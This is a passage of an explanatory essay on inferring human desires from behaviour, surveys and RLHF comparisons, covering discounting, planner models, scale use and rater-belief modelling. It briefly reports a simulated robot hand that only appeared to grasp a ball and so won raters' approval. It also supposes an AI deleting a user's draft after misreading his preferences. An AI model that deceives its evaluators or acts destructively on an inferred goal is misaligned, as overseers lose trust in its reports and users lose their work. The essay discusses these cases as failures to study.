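An example with invented numbers shows how discounting explains this. Suppose a donut is worth 10 when she eats it and −8 one step later, while a meal at the cafe is worth 9. The cafe is six steps away, the donut shop on the route is four steps away, and the other branch is three steps away in a different direction. With $k = 1$, the cafe is worth 9/7, or about 1.29, when she sets out, and a donut from the other branch is worth 10/4 − 8/5 = 0.90, so she heads for the cafe. When she is one step from the shop on her route, a donut there is worth 10/2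 − 8/3, or about 2.33, and the cafe, now three steps away, is worth 9/4 = 2.25, so she goes into the shop.

Evans and his co-authors call Alice naive because she doesn't foresee her change of mind. Beth has similar desires but is sophisticated, meaning she predicts her own future choices correctly. She takes a longer route that avoids the shop. If the detour is eight steps long, the cafe is worth 9/9 = 1 to her at the start, which is still more than a donut from the nearer branch is worth.

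To work backwards from a walk, the model starts with many possible people, who differ in their desires, beliefs, impatience, noisiness and type. It then uses Bayes' rule to give more probability to those who would be more likely to take that walk. With the donut values above and $k = 1$, Alice's walk implies that the cafe is worth between 6.3 and about 9.3 to her. If it were worth less, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted the donut. A perfectly patient person who walked straight to the cafe would have shown only that she valued it at more than 2.

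*Human irrationality* has an example of the same effect. A rational person keeps away from a hole whichever of two rewards is larger, so an observer can't tell from her caution which one she prefers. An optimist risks the hole to reach the larger one. In both cases, though, the observer must know about the bias. Someone who took the optimist for a careful planner would conclude that she valued the reward enough to justify the risk.

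How precisely the cafe's value can be inferred from Alice's walk depends on her impatience. At $k = 0.5$ the walk implies a value between about 5.3 and 6.7, and at $k = 2$ between about 7.0 and 12.1. The paper's inferences show a similar pattern. Beth's route is most plausible when the cafe's appeal and her impatience are in balance, because someone who wanted the cafe enough could have walked past the donuts safely.

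Beth may also have acted on a false belief. If a noodle shop near her route is closed, she may have been on her way there without knowing. The more probable the model considers it that she believed the shop was open, the more probable it considers it that she wanted noodles. If she knew the shop was closed, her walk is no evidence about whether she wanted noodles. The observer can't tell these cases apart from one walk, and so needs to find out what she knew.

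Observing more walks helps a little. After seeing the same agent choose donuts twice and the cafe once, the model gives only a 0.59 probability that the agent prefers the cafe. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and has to treat one of the episodes as noise. The 0.59 figure rises if the designers assume beforehand that very noisy choices are unlikely, so that assumption partly determines whether the model infers a weak-willed agent or an erratic one.

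Since nobody knows what an imaginary walker wants, Evans and his co-authors compared the model with human judges. They told 120 people that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants and showed them two earlier walks that suggested a preference for the cafe. The participants rated explanations of a new walk on a scale from 1 to 3. They gave the highest rating to giving in to temptation for Alice's walk and to avoiding temptation for Beth's. They found it less plausible that the walker wanted variety, liked long walks or simply preferred donuts.

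This is good evidence that the added steps resemble the ones people use to explain each other's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the inferred desires are right. The earlier walks had already pointed the judges towards the cafe, and the judges may share the model's assumptions. A harder test would use someone whose desires the researchers already knew.

### Learning the errors from data

The designers of the restaurant model chose its biases by hand. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes how this can go wrong. A student starts a paper a month early, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline because he underestimated the work. If the model allows only for hyperbolic discounting, it may infer that he enjoys long nights of writing. An AI trying to help him might then delete his draft so that he can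 enjoy writing it again.

Nobody can list all the ways people err, so Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner, the process that turns desires into actions, from behaviour. Since an unrestricted planner can fit any desire to any behaviour, they assumed that a person plans the same way in sufficiently similar environments. The behaviour could still be explained by a person who has the opposite desires and acts against them, so they also assumed either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks.

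Their planner is a value iteration network, a neural network that takes a map and a reward for each place on it and outputs a policy. Its layers repeatedly use nearby places to estimate how good each place is, much as a rational planner would. Training can change how it makes these estimates, so the network can learn to plan like someone who is overconfident or short-sighted.

When some rewards are known, the method first adjusts the planner network until it behaves as the person did in the tasks with known rewards. It then holds the planner fixed and adjusts the rewards in the other tasks until the planner's behaviour matches the person's there too. When no rewards are known, the method learns the planner and the rewards together, while pulling the planner towards optimal behaviour.

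Known rewards can help separate the ticket buyer's beliefs from her desires. Suppose researchers invite her to play a lottery whose odds and cash prizes they set, so they can work out that a ticket is truly worth −0.5 to her. She buys 71% of the time, so the ticket appears to be worth 0.9, and her beliefs must add 1.4. If they add the same amount at the kiosk, where a ticket appears to be worth 0.4, her desire there is −1, which is correct. But a national jackpot may bias her more than a small cash prize does, and then the true value at the kiosk is lower still. Shah and colleagues call their assumption about similar environments strong because people probably have different biases in different tasks.

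Assuming that people are close to optimal requires less data but has a worse side effect. In the seat belt example, it rules out the anti-greedy explanation but favours the greedy one, which treats the man's bad habit as a desire.

In tests on simulated people with various kinds of bias, learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact calculation, and this loss was much larger than the benefit, even when some rewards were known. An exact planner with a slightly wrong model of the person did better overall. Shah and colleagues conclude that, for the foreseeable future, designers need something between a flexible learned planner and a fixed list of known biases.

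Part of that conclusion concerns the neural networks of 2019, and the researchers expected the method to improve with better ones. But even a perfect network would need the assumptions to distinguish the student's misjudgement from a love of writing at night.

### How far ahead do people look?

A model of the planner can also depart from the usual assumption in a single respect, chosen because psychologists have independent evidence for it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) does this for planning depth, the number of steps ahead a person looks. Earlier experiments had found that people plan only a limited number of steps ahead, and fewer under time pressure.

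Their method, SC-AIRL, builds on adversarial IRL, in which a classifier learns to distinguish a participant's actions from those of an artificial player. The classifier also supplies the reward that the player learns to maximise, so the player gradually becomes harder to tell from the participant. SC-AIRL trains several players with the same reward. Each adds up that reward over a different number of steps and uses a learned estimate for all later steps. A separate network, the router, sets each player's weight in a given situation.

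Kim and colleagues used data from 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The pedestrian players looked 2, 3, 5 or 10 steps ahead, and the drivers looked 12 to 24 steps ahead, or 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The table gives the share of actions each method predicted correctly in episodes it had not trained on.

| Method | Infers a reward | Pedestrians | Drivers |
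|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | Yes | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| Several depths, weights fixed during an episode | Yes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| SC-AIRL, weights vary with the situation | Yes | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Copying the participant's actions | No | 68.9% | 79.4% |

Among methods that infer a reward, adding depth clearly improved the fit, but copying the participants predicted their actions even better. On the highway, participants did nothing on 79.4% of the test steps, so a program that always predicted "nothing" would have been right more often than SC-AIRL. The methods that infer a reward look better when they act on their own for a whole episode. In that test, SC-AIRL came slightly closer than copying did to matching the share of drivers who overtook every car.

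Some of the improvement came from weighting each way of planning by when it applied, rather than from a better account of what people want. SC-AIRL learns the reward before it trains the router, and doesn't change the reward afterwards. In one of the highway runs, the players predicted 68.8% of actions with equal weights and 72.0% with the router's weights, using the same reward.

Kim and colleagues compared the reward inferred by SC-AIRL with the reward from standard adversarial IRL and found correlations of about 0.75 for pedestrians and 0.86 for drivers. The rewards from two runs of SC-AIRL had correlations of about 0.80 and 0.87, so using a different planner changed the reward only a little more than repeating the training did. The reward is therefore fairly stable, but it could still be wrong, because both methods learned from the same behaviour in much the same way and could share a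 mistake.

The pedestrian reward favoured stepping forward over waiting in all ten combinations of road position and traffic examined, although participants waited more often in six of them. That is a sensible division between desire and planning for people who want to cross but wait because of the cars.

Each task had a real score, which would have allowed a more direct test of the inferred rewards. Pedestrians earned points for moving forward and for finishing early, and lost between 100 and 1,000 for being hit, depending on the colour of the car. Drivers earned points at a rate that rose with the square of their speed and lost 200 for a crash. Kim and colleagues report comparing the inferred rewards only with other inferred rewards and with actions. They say they treat the inferred reward as a description of one participant in one environment, not as an identifiable true reward.

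Even a close match with the score would need careful interpretation, because the researchers had already supplied some of the task's aim by giving the players a separate reward at the end of an episode during training, such as a penalty for a collision. A mismatch would also be ambiguous, because a pedestrian might care more about avoiding the words "YOU DIED" on the screen than about earning a bonus of up to about $3.60 for a good score.

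The evidence about planning depth is uneven. Inferred depth changed more in more impulsive drivers when they came near another vehicle, with a correlation of 0.42 after allowing for their scores. The corresponding pedestrian result was weaker and could easily be due to chance. The highway measure also varied a lot between training runs. If people just act more randomly near vehicles, the method may record this as a change in depth. Kim and colleagues suggest deliberately changing how far ahead people plan, for example through time pressure, which would provide evidence about the planning step that ordinary driving can't.

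### A person who is still learning

The models so far treat a person's errors as permanent. But someone new to a film service may try several genres before she settles on thrillers, and a recommender that mistakes her early choices for lasting tastes will misjudge her. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies what an observer can infer while the person is still learning. She sees the reward from each choice, but the observer sees only her choices.

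Abdel Sadek and colleagues first suppose that she is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average reward she loses per choice, compared with always choosing the best option, shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then simply guess that her favourite is whatever she chose last. They prove that, when there is only one situation to learn about, following these guesses loses at most one unit more in total than the known limit on her own losses.

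Her behaviour may not show how strong her desires are. Suppose she watches one film from each genre and then watches only thrillers, the genre she liked best. She would do the same whether she found comedies nearly as good or unbearable. The researchers prove that no method is guaranteed to learn reward sizes from every no-regret learner, however long the observation lasts. This matters when a recommender runs out of thrillers, because her choices don't show whether she would enjoy a comedy instead.

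The observer can learn more if the person never becomes a perfect chooser. Abdel Sadek and colleagues consider a person whose estimates of the rewards approach the truth, but who goes on choosing according to the Boltzmann formula. She still picks inferior options, and picks them more often the closer their rewards are to the best. The observer can count her choices over the whole period and find the rewards for which the formula gives those frequencies. Her early choices distort the count, but their share of it shrinks. The observer needs to know $\beta$ and also the sum of the rewards, because adding the same amount to every reward would not change her choices.

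Suppose the ticket buyer overrates a ticket by 1.4 on the first day, and her error then falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of days. After 100 days she has bought on about 32% of them, which gives an estimated desire of −0.73. After 10,000 days the figures are 27.4% and −0.97. In the original example, where her error was permanent, 10,000 days only increased the model's confidence that she wanted the tickets.

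The assumption that her errors go away by themselves is reasonable for films, since she finds out by the end of the evening whether she enjoyed one. It is doubtful for lotteries, because she learns very little from losing every week about whether the chance of winning is one in a million or one in ten million. People's most persistent errors are likely to be the ones that experience doesn't correct, and the method would record these as desires.

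### What the economists assume

Economists have inferred rewards from sequences of choices for decades, often to predict the effect of a policy that no government has tried. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax has changed so little that past data can't show directly what a lower one would do. Researchers inferred what drivers wanted from the choices they made under the high tax, then calculated how they would behave under different taxes. They concluded that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would benefit most citizens, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions.

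Such a conclusion requires a particular reward function. The standard assumptions that single one out are easiest to see in the formula for a person who fits the maximum-entropy model with $\beta = 1$. Her reward for action $a$ in situation $s$ is

$$r(s,a) = \ln P(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The observer can see $P(a \mid s)$, how often she takes action $a$ in situation $s$, but not $V(s)$, how good it is for her to be in that situation, including everything she expects to follow. Her discount factor is $\gamma$.

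Now suppose the observer knows the reward for one action, perhaps doing nothing, in every situation. The only unknowns in the formula for that action are then the values $V$. There is one such equation for each situation, and together they have exactly one solution if $\gamma$ is below 1. The observer can then use the formula to calculate every other reward. The reward function can no longer contain a hidden loan, because any such loan would change the known reward in at least one situation.

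The solution is only as accurate as the discount factor and the $P(s' \mid s,a)$ used to compute it. The discount factor must be hers, and $P(s' \mid s,a)$ must describe what she believes will follow from each action, even if she is mistaken. The reference action is also a bigger assumption than it looks. Setting the reward for doing nothing to zero in every state implies that an idle day in bed with flu is as pleasant as an idle day in good health. A model with this assumption may predict all her present choices perfectly and still underestimate how much she wants to get well.

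Variation across environments can replace some of these assumptions. Suppose an employer asks a man to work extra Saturdays, and promises him a free weekday a week later for each one. We don't know how much he minds the shift, how much he wants the free day, how strongly he discounts the future, or how much he trusts the promise. Staying at home is worth 0 to him. The employer varies the offer by adding cash, which is worth 1 to him, or by delaying everything she has promised until the second week.

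| Promise | Wait | Saturdays he works | Apparent value of working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free day | One week | 60% | 0.400 |
| Free day and cash | One week | 75% | 1.120 |
| Free day | Two weeks | 53% | 0.112 |
| Free day and cash | Two weeks | 67% | 0.688 |

Adding the cash raises the apparent value by 0.720 when he waits one week, but by only 0.576 when he waits two. The extra week therefore takes 0.144 off something worth 1. It takes twice as much, 0.288, off the free day, so the free day must be worth 2. From a week away, the free day contributes 2 × 0.720 = 1.440 to the apparent value. Since the total is 0.400, the shift itself must be worth −1.040.

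The four rates don't show why a promise of cash worth 1 counts for only 0.720. He may keep 80% of a reward's value for each week of waiting and think there is a 90% chance that the employer will keep her word. Or he may discount hyperbolically with $k = 1/3$ and put that chance at 96%. Both accounts give all four rates exactly. The free day is worth 2 and the shift −1.040 under either account, so his desires are identifiable here even though the split between his beliefs and his impatience is not.

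So a model can have more steps than the data can separate without losing the desire, as long as the data include a comparison that passes through the same steps as the thing being measured. Here the promise of cash is that comparison. For it to work, the cash must be worth 1 to him, and he must distrust the two promises equally. Adding the cash must also not change how he feels about the shift, as it might if he had been working Saturdays as a favour.

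### What one desire implies about another

A person's desires can also be evidence about each other, because people want many things as a means to something else. If the ticket buyer wants tickets only for the money, her desire for a ticket should follow from her desire for money and the true odds. Suppose her other purchases show that the price of a ticket is worth 2 to her, and that a chance at the prize, at the true odds, would be worth 1. A ticket is then worth 1 − 2 = −1 to her, and the remaining 1.4 must be error. This determines the belief step without anyone having to teach her the odds.

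The inference depends on her wanting the ticket only for the money. If she also gets 1.4 of pleasure from daydreaming, the ticket is worth 0.4 and she makes no mistake. The relation between means and end is therefore evidence only if the AI already knows what she wants the ticket for.

Doubling the prize could help to settle that. The chance of winning is then really worth 2. If she has been overrating her odds by a constant factor, so that a chance worth 1 seemed to be worth 2.4, the chance now seems to be worth 4.8. After subtracting the price of 2, the ticket seems to be worth 2.8, and she buys on 94% of days. If she had the odds right and gets the same pleasure from daydreaming as before, the ticket is worth 2 − 2 + 1.4 = 1.4, and she buys on 80% of days. But a larger prize may make for better daydreams. If her pleasure doubles along with the prize, the ticket is worth 2.8, and she buys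 on 94% of days under either explanation.

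## What do survey answers and other stated preferences measure?

The obvious way to find out whether the ticket buyer enjoys her evening of daydreaming is to ask her. One honest answer could settle the question, which her purchases can't do, however many the AI observes. But answering is also behaviour, so an AI that relies on her answer needs some account of how she turned a feeling into words or a number.

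The comparisons used in RLHF are also stated preferences, so developers already rely heavily on what people say they prefer. The problems with surveys therefore affect language models too.

### A robot that sorts cubes and eggs

Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning*, from October 2019, shows how much we can build by taking answers more or less at face value. Armstrong imagines a robot that was carelessly trained to sort red cubes ("rubes") from blue eggs ("bleggs"). The objects arrive on a conveyor belt, and the robot can put them in bins or on the floor. He supposes that we can question the robot, instead of inferring its desires from how it sorts.

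Each question is a one-step hypothetical, which briefly describes a situation so that the listener imagines it and forms a preference. The answer is a partial preference, which compares two situations that differ in one respect and has a weight for its strength. The robot gives slightly different weights when the phrasing changes, so Armstrong uses the average and records the spread.

He wants short questions because a long conversation can create new preferences. But even a short question can produce a complicated answer. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of asking whether ten firefighters should save a relic from the fire at Notre-Dame, with a 10% chance that all ten die. One person might say no at once because no object is worth a life. Another might consider that the risk amounts to one expected death, that millions of people would enjoy the relic, and that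 firefighters accept danger as part of the job, and then also say no. The second person's answer combines many partial preferences, and the method should record those instead of the "no".

The robot's answers about rubes don't quite fit together. It prefers a rube in the right bin to one in the wrong bin with a weight of 20. It also prefers the right bin to the floor by 12, and the floor to the wrong bin by 12, which would put the two bins 24 apart. Armstrong's rule, which *Toy model piece #5* explains, picks the utilities whose gaps come closest to the stated weights. If the floor is worth 0, the right bin $x$ and the wrong bin $-x$, the rule minimises

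$$20(2x-20)^2 + 12(x-12)^2 + 12(x-12)^2$$

The first answer alone would make $x$ equal to 10 and the other two would make it 12. The minimum is at about 10.46. Each weight appears twice in its term, once as the size of the gap and once as the importance of getting that gap right. The post says that these could differ in principle but generally go together in humans.

The robot also has preferences about its preferences. One is that it should treat rubes and bleggs symmetrically. That preference has a strength of 1, so it moves every weight one unit towards the symmetrical value, and the same calculation then gives new utilities.

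| Comparison | Rubes | Bleggs | Rubes, adjusted | Bleggs, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin over wrong bin | 20 | 17 | 19 | 18 |
| Right bin over floor | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Floor over wrong bin | 12 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Value of the right bin | 10.46 | 8.60 | 9.84 | 9.22 |

Another of these higher-level preferences is that only the bins should matter. It cancels the robot's opinions about the conveyor belt, which is useful because they lead to implausible values. The robot dislikes each step that an object takes along the belt, but it has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg elsewhere. Since no answer connects the two groups, the rule gives them the same average, and a blegg at the start of the belt ends up with a value of +2. Armstrong says that these values would never be positive under a common-sense reading.

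Answers can also depend on when the question is asked. Suppose two robots are sorting objects in the same room. Before they start, the first robot doesn't care which of them sorts an object, but halfway through it badly wants to have done at least as much as the other. Armstrong's method uses the robot's higher-level preferences to decide which answer counts. If the robot would rather be judged by its later estimates, the method uses those, even if the robot wrongly predicted what they would be.

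The great advantage of this method is that it makes the desires explicit. Anyone can trace the 10.46 to three answers and dispute any of them, which nobody can do with a network that only predicts. But the method relies on a good deal that Armstrong openly assumes, including that machine learning will correctly identify which differences between phrasings are noise and that the robot's symbols refer to the right objects. The rule also handles disagreement between answers by compromise. That is sensible if the errors are scattered around the truth, but it doesn't remove an error that affects all the answers in the same way, so that error ends up in the utility function.

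Steiner's objection about inconsistent rating scales concerns an error of this kind. People don't know they make it, so asking them about it won't help.

### Five small things against one large one

Suppose four things are worth 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 to a woman, and she rates them 2, 4, 6 and 8. An AI that treats her ratings as amounts of value will conclude that five of the least valuable thing are worth 10 and one of the most valuable is worth 8. If values add up, the five are worth 5 to her and the one is worth 1,000. An AI choosing for her would therefore pick the five, which are worth 200 times less.

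Nothing in her answers looks wrong. Her ratings are in the right order, they never contradict each other, and she would give the same ones tomorrow. As in the kiosk example, more data would only make the AI more confident in its mistake.

A response model that describes how she turns a value $v$ into a rating $r$ can undo the distortion. Here it is

$$r = 2 + 2\log_{10} v \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = 10^{(r-2)/2}$$

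With this formula, the AI can convert a rating of 8 back to 1,000 and a rating of 2 back to 1, but it has to get the formula from somewhere. *Preferences and How to Learn Them*, a set of notes, points out that even a rational person's numerical answers reveal only some function of value, and that the function isn't unique. Without further information, the AI can learn the order of the four things from their ratings, but not the distances between them.

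It would help to know the true value of something she has rated, though perhaps less than one would expect. Suppose the AI knows for certain that she rates a thing worth 1 as 2 and a thing worth 1,000 as 8. Three simple response models pass through both points:

| How ratings depend on value | Value behind a rating of 4 | Value behind a rating of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 334 | 667 |
| Power of the value | 32 | 238 |
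| Logarithm | 10 | 100 |

On the straight line, five things rated 4 are worth more than one thing rated 8, but on the other two curves they are worth far less. The AI therefore needs to know the shape of the curve as well as its ends, which requires several known values spread across the range.

Small errors also grow when the model turns ratings back into values. If she rounds to whole numbers, her 8 could stand for anything from about 560 to 1,780. If each tenfold increase really adds 1.8 points instead of 2, the same 8 stands for 2,150.

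Asking about gaps, as Armstrong does, might reveal the problem. If a person understates large gaps more than small ones, their direct answer for a large gap will be less than the sum of their answers for the smaller gaps within it. The robot's answers have this pattern, with a direct answer of 20 against a sum of 24 for rubes, and 17 against 18 for bleggs. Armstrong made the numbers up, and his rule treats the mismatch as noise, which is reasonable for two cases. If a real person's answers for large gaps repeatedly fell short, it would be better to adjust those answers upward than to split the difference.

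### Birds in oil ponds

Economists faced this difficulty when they tried to price things that nobody sells. In a contingent valuation survey, they describe a public good, such as a clean lake, and ask people what they would pay for it. In court, the answers can help determine what a company owes for an oil spill.

William Desvousges and colleagues (1993), whose work Exxon funded, asked shoppers at two malls what they would pay to stop migratory waterfowl dying in ponds of waste oil. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, a second read 20,000 and a third read 200,000. Their average answers were about $80, $78 and $88, so the third group offered about a tenth more than the first to save a hundred times as many birds.

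This is worse than the ratings of 2, 4, 6 and 8, which at least keep the order. No response model can recover a concern for the number of birds from answers that barely depend on that number. Perhaps the shoppers were paying to express sympathy with birds in general, or naming what they usually give to a good cause. The questionnaires also described the deaths as much less than 1%, less than 1% and about 2% of the population. Shoppers who went by the percentages would have taken each figure to mean hardly any birds, and so would have been answering a slightly different question from the one the researchers intended.

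Economists disputed how typical the result is. Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman claimed in 1994 that, apart from tests by Exxon and by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, few studies had given the different versions to separate groups of people. Separate groups matter because someone who sees both versions can adjust her second answer to look consistent with her first. Richard Carson replied in *Contingent Valuation Surveys* that there were more than 30 such tests. So the bird study, though often cited, can't represent all surveys.

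Such a test is a low bar for value learning, though, because people pass if they would pay clearly more for the larger good. The woman with the four ratings would pass easily, but an AI that treated her ratings as amounts would still make terrible trade-offs for her.

Adding-up tests are stricter. They check whether the amount people say they would pay for a whole programme equals what they would pay for its first part plus what they would pay for the rest once they have that part. Desvousges, Mathews and Train ran one in 2015, and researchers were still arguing about it in 2024. Whitehead (2024) concedes one mistake in his criticism of their paper but says that correcting it changes none of his conclusions. He defends as standard practice most of the eleven other mistakes they allege.

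The wording of a question can even reverse people's answers. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Kahneman described a disease that would kill 600 people. When told that one programme would certainly save 200 of them, 72% of respondents preferred it to a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When told that 400 would certainly die under the same programme, only 22% preferred it. Armstrong's remedy of averaging over phrasings doesn't help here, because the average depends on how often each phrasing is used. With equal numbers of each, 47% choose the certain outcome. If three quarters of the questions mention saving, about 60% do. Somebody still has to decide which phrasing reveals what people want, or whether they had a settled preference at all.

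### Two people who both answer seven

Surveys of well-being ask people to rate their lives on a numerical scale, but someone who answers 7 may be no better off than someone who answers 5. *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) measures such differences with calibration questions, which are designed to have the same objective answer for everybody. If two people answer them differently, they must be using the scale differently.

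The resulting response model has two numbers for each person. The Unjournal, which publishes reviews of working papers, describes them as a "shifter" for where the person centres the scale and a "stretcher" for how widely they spread their answers. Suppose Ann and Ben both rate their own lives 7, and both also rate two described lives that belong at 3 and 7 on a common scale. Ann rates the described lives 4 and 8, which is one point too high each time, so her own life is a 6 on the common scale. Ben rates them 4 and 6, so each point on his scale covers two points on the common one, and his own life is a 9.

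Benjamin and colleagues found that about 3,350 online workers differed substantially in how they used the response scale, and that these differences were correlated with demographic characteristics. The correlation is the bigger problem, because differences in scale use that vary with age or income look like differences in well-being when groups are compared. Random differences would largely cancel out. Both reviewers in The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025) rated the paper 95, though they reviewed an interim version.

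The correction assumes that Ben judges his own life by the same standards as the described lives. It also assumes that each person's scale is linear. Two calibration points are enough to fit a line for each person, but not to detect a logarithmic scale, as the table of three curves shows.

Barrington-Leigh (2024) models a different habit, answering only in focal values such as 0, 5 and 10. Suppose two groups of people all have a true satisfaction of 8. The better-educated group uses the whole scale and answers 8. Half of the other group round to the nearest focal value and answer 10, so their group averages 9, and education appears to lower satisfaction by one point. He finds that education and, to a lesser extent, income predict who answers this way. His model estimates what everyone would have answered on the full scale. His results help explain why earlier research found that education,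 after allowing for income, had little effect on satisfaction or even reduced it. They also imply that the same research underestimated how much income matters.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) re-examined more than 40,000 estimates from over 80 papers in economics journals, allowing for the mild departures from a straight line that its own experiments had found. The signs of the estimates were very robust, but their relative sizes were unreliable. The estimates can therefore help a researcher who wants to know whether unemployment makes people unhappy. They are much less useful for building an AI to act for people, because most of its decisions would be about how much of one good thing to give up for another.

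### When raters compare

Raters comparing two outputs don't need a scale, which seems to avoid these problems. But a reward function also has to represent how much better one output is than the other, and the Boltzmann formula calculates this from how often people disagree or change their minds. If 60% of raters choose A over B, the formula gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study what happens when those frequencies depend on information the reward model doesn't have. They call this hidden context, and it includes raters who want different things, raters whose thinking makes them look irrational, and data that people labelled by different criteria. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A by 1 unit and the other 40% prefer B by 10. On average, B is better by 3.4. But if nobody makes mistakes, A wins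 60% of the comparisons, and the standard method puts it ahead by 0.4, because the comparisons don't record how strongly each rater prefers an option.

Even a single rater has to compare two things by some rule, and the AI has to know which. When researchers train a robot or a game player this way, they show raters pairs of short clips and usually assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, call that sum the partial return. They propose that people instead prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that falls less short of the best possible decisions:

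$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big(\text{rewards in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big)$$

Here $V^*$ is what a situation is worth to someone who makes the best choices from then on. (This version is for tasks without chance. Where chance plays a part, their measure judges each action by its expected result, so good luck earns no credit.)

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 and the goal is five steps away. One clip shows two steps towards the goal and another shows two steps away. Both have a partial return of −2, so under the usual assumption a rater is equally likely to choose either. The first clip has a regret of 0. The second ends seven steps from the goal and has a regret of 4, so under the regret rule a rater prefers the first clip 98% of the time, and most people would surely prefer it too.

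The rule raters follow also determines whether unlimited comparisons would reveal the right reward function. Knox and colleagues prove that if raters follow the regret rule, comparisons between all possible clips identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. This can fail in several ways if raters follow the partial return rule instead.

Comparisons can fail to show which action is better when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risk is worth taking if the prize is 11 but not if it is 9. A rater who always prefers the larger sum ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so her answers don't show whether to take the risk. If she sometimes errs, her error rate depends on the prize, but under the Boltzmann formula she would prefer safety to a win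 only about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11, and once in 8,100 if it is 9. Few projects could collect enough comparisons to measure this difference. A rater who follows the regret rule ranks both the winning and the losing clip above the safe one if the prize is 11, and below it if the prize is 9, so a handful of her answers shows whether the risk is worth taking.

Adding the same amount to the reward for every step also changes no comparison between clips of equal length. If the AI infers a reward of 1 per step when the true reward is −1, the partial return rule still gives the same comparisons. But under the inferred reward, the AI gains by never reaching the goal. Finally, comparisons between one-step clips carry no information about the discount factor. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known language model applications use such clips.

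These theorems apply to raters who follow a given rule exactly, and they don't establish whether real people follow either rule. Knox and colleagues taught online workers to steer a delivery van across a 10 by 10 grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks changed the score by a dollar or two. Each worker then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing workers who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

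The regret rule gave the workers' choices a typical probability of 57%, a real but small advantage over 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Its reward functions led to near-perfect driving more often than those from partial return when there were only 18 to 90 comparisons to learn from, but both rules always led to near-perfect driving with 180 or more. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons purely to help partial return. Without that batch, partial return produced a van that did worse than one moving at random.

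The workers had learned what everything was worth before they compared any clips, so the experiment tests how people compare clips when the desire is given. This also made it easy to exclude unreliable raters, because anyone who preferred hitting a sheep had evidently misunderstood or wasn't paying attention. There is no such check for people's own desires, and excluding raters with strange preferences would decide in advance what the AI is supposed to learn.

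Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the quality of a decision or how well it turned out, and that training or interface design can influence which they do. If so, a rater who watches someone buy a winning lottery ticket may approve or disapprove depending on how the interface words the question. Hatgis-Kessell and others (2025) have since studied how to get raters to conform to a chosen model. This might make their answers easier to interpret, provided that the training changes only how they compare options, not what they want.

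### What the rater thought she saw

A rater can also judge sensibly and report accurately but be wrong about what happened. In an early experiment to train a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, raters watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was in front of the ball and only appeared to hold it. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose interpreting such approval according to what the rater believed she saw. If the AI correctly models her as believing that the hand had grasped the ball, it can treat her approval as good evidence that she wants the hand to grasp the ball.

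In one example, a child called Alice rates four stories. In this model, she values certain features of an outcome, and her rating is the sum of each feature's value multiplied by how much of that feature she believes is present.

| Story | Rule-breaking | Non-linear telling | Scariness | Moral lessons | Alice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
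| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

Only one set of values fits all four of Alice's ratings. She values rule-breaking at −2, non-linear telling at 2, scariness at 1 and moral lessons at −1. Four ratings are enough because the AI already knows which features matter and how much of each she perceives.

The method helps when the rater misses something. Suppose a programmer gives valid code 5 points and takes off 10 for a security flaw. She rates a valid program 5 because she has overlooked its flaw. An AI that sees the flaw and assumes she saw it too will infer that flaws don't bother her. If the AI knows she overlooked it, it will infer nothing about flaws, because her rating is compatible with any attitude to them, even liking them. She then spots the flaw in another valid program and rates it −5. If the AI takes her beliefs into account, a 10-point deduction for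 flaws fits both ratings. Otherwise it has two different ratings for what looks like the same kind of program, and if it already knows how many points valid code earns, its best compromise is a 5-point deduction.

Lang and Forré show that such ambiguity disappears if the features of every possible outcome are some combination of the features that the rater believes she sees in the examples. She may misjudge many of the examples, but she has to notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes. If no rater ever recognises a kind of flaw, modelling their beliefs won't reveal how much they would mind it.

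The AI also needs a model of what raters believe. Lang and Forré mention a trivial one whose only feature is "goodness". It fits any ratings, but the AI must already know how good everything is. For a useful model, they suggest using the internal activity of a very capable AI model as the features. A second version of that AI model would stand in for the rater. Developers might produce it by prompting the original to think like a typical human evaluator, by fine-tuning it, or by taking a copy from earlier in training that still has some of the rater's blind spots. They would use the raters' feedback to fit a reward to the second version's features, then apply that reward to the original model's features.

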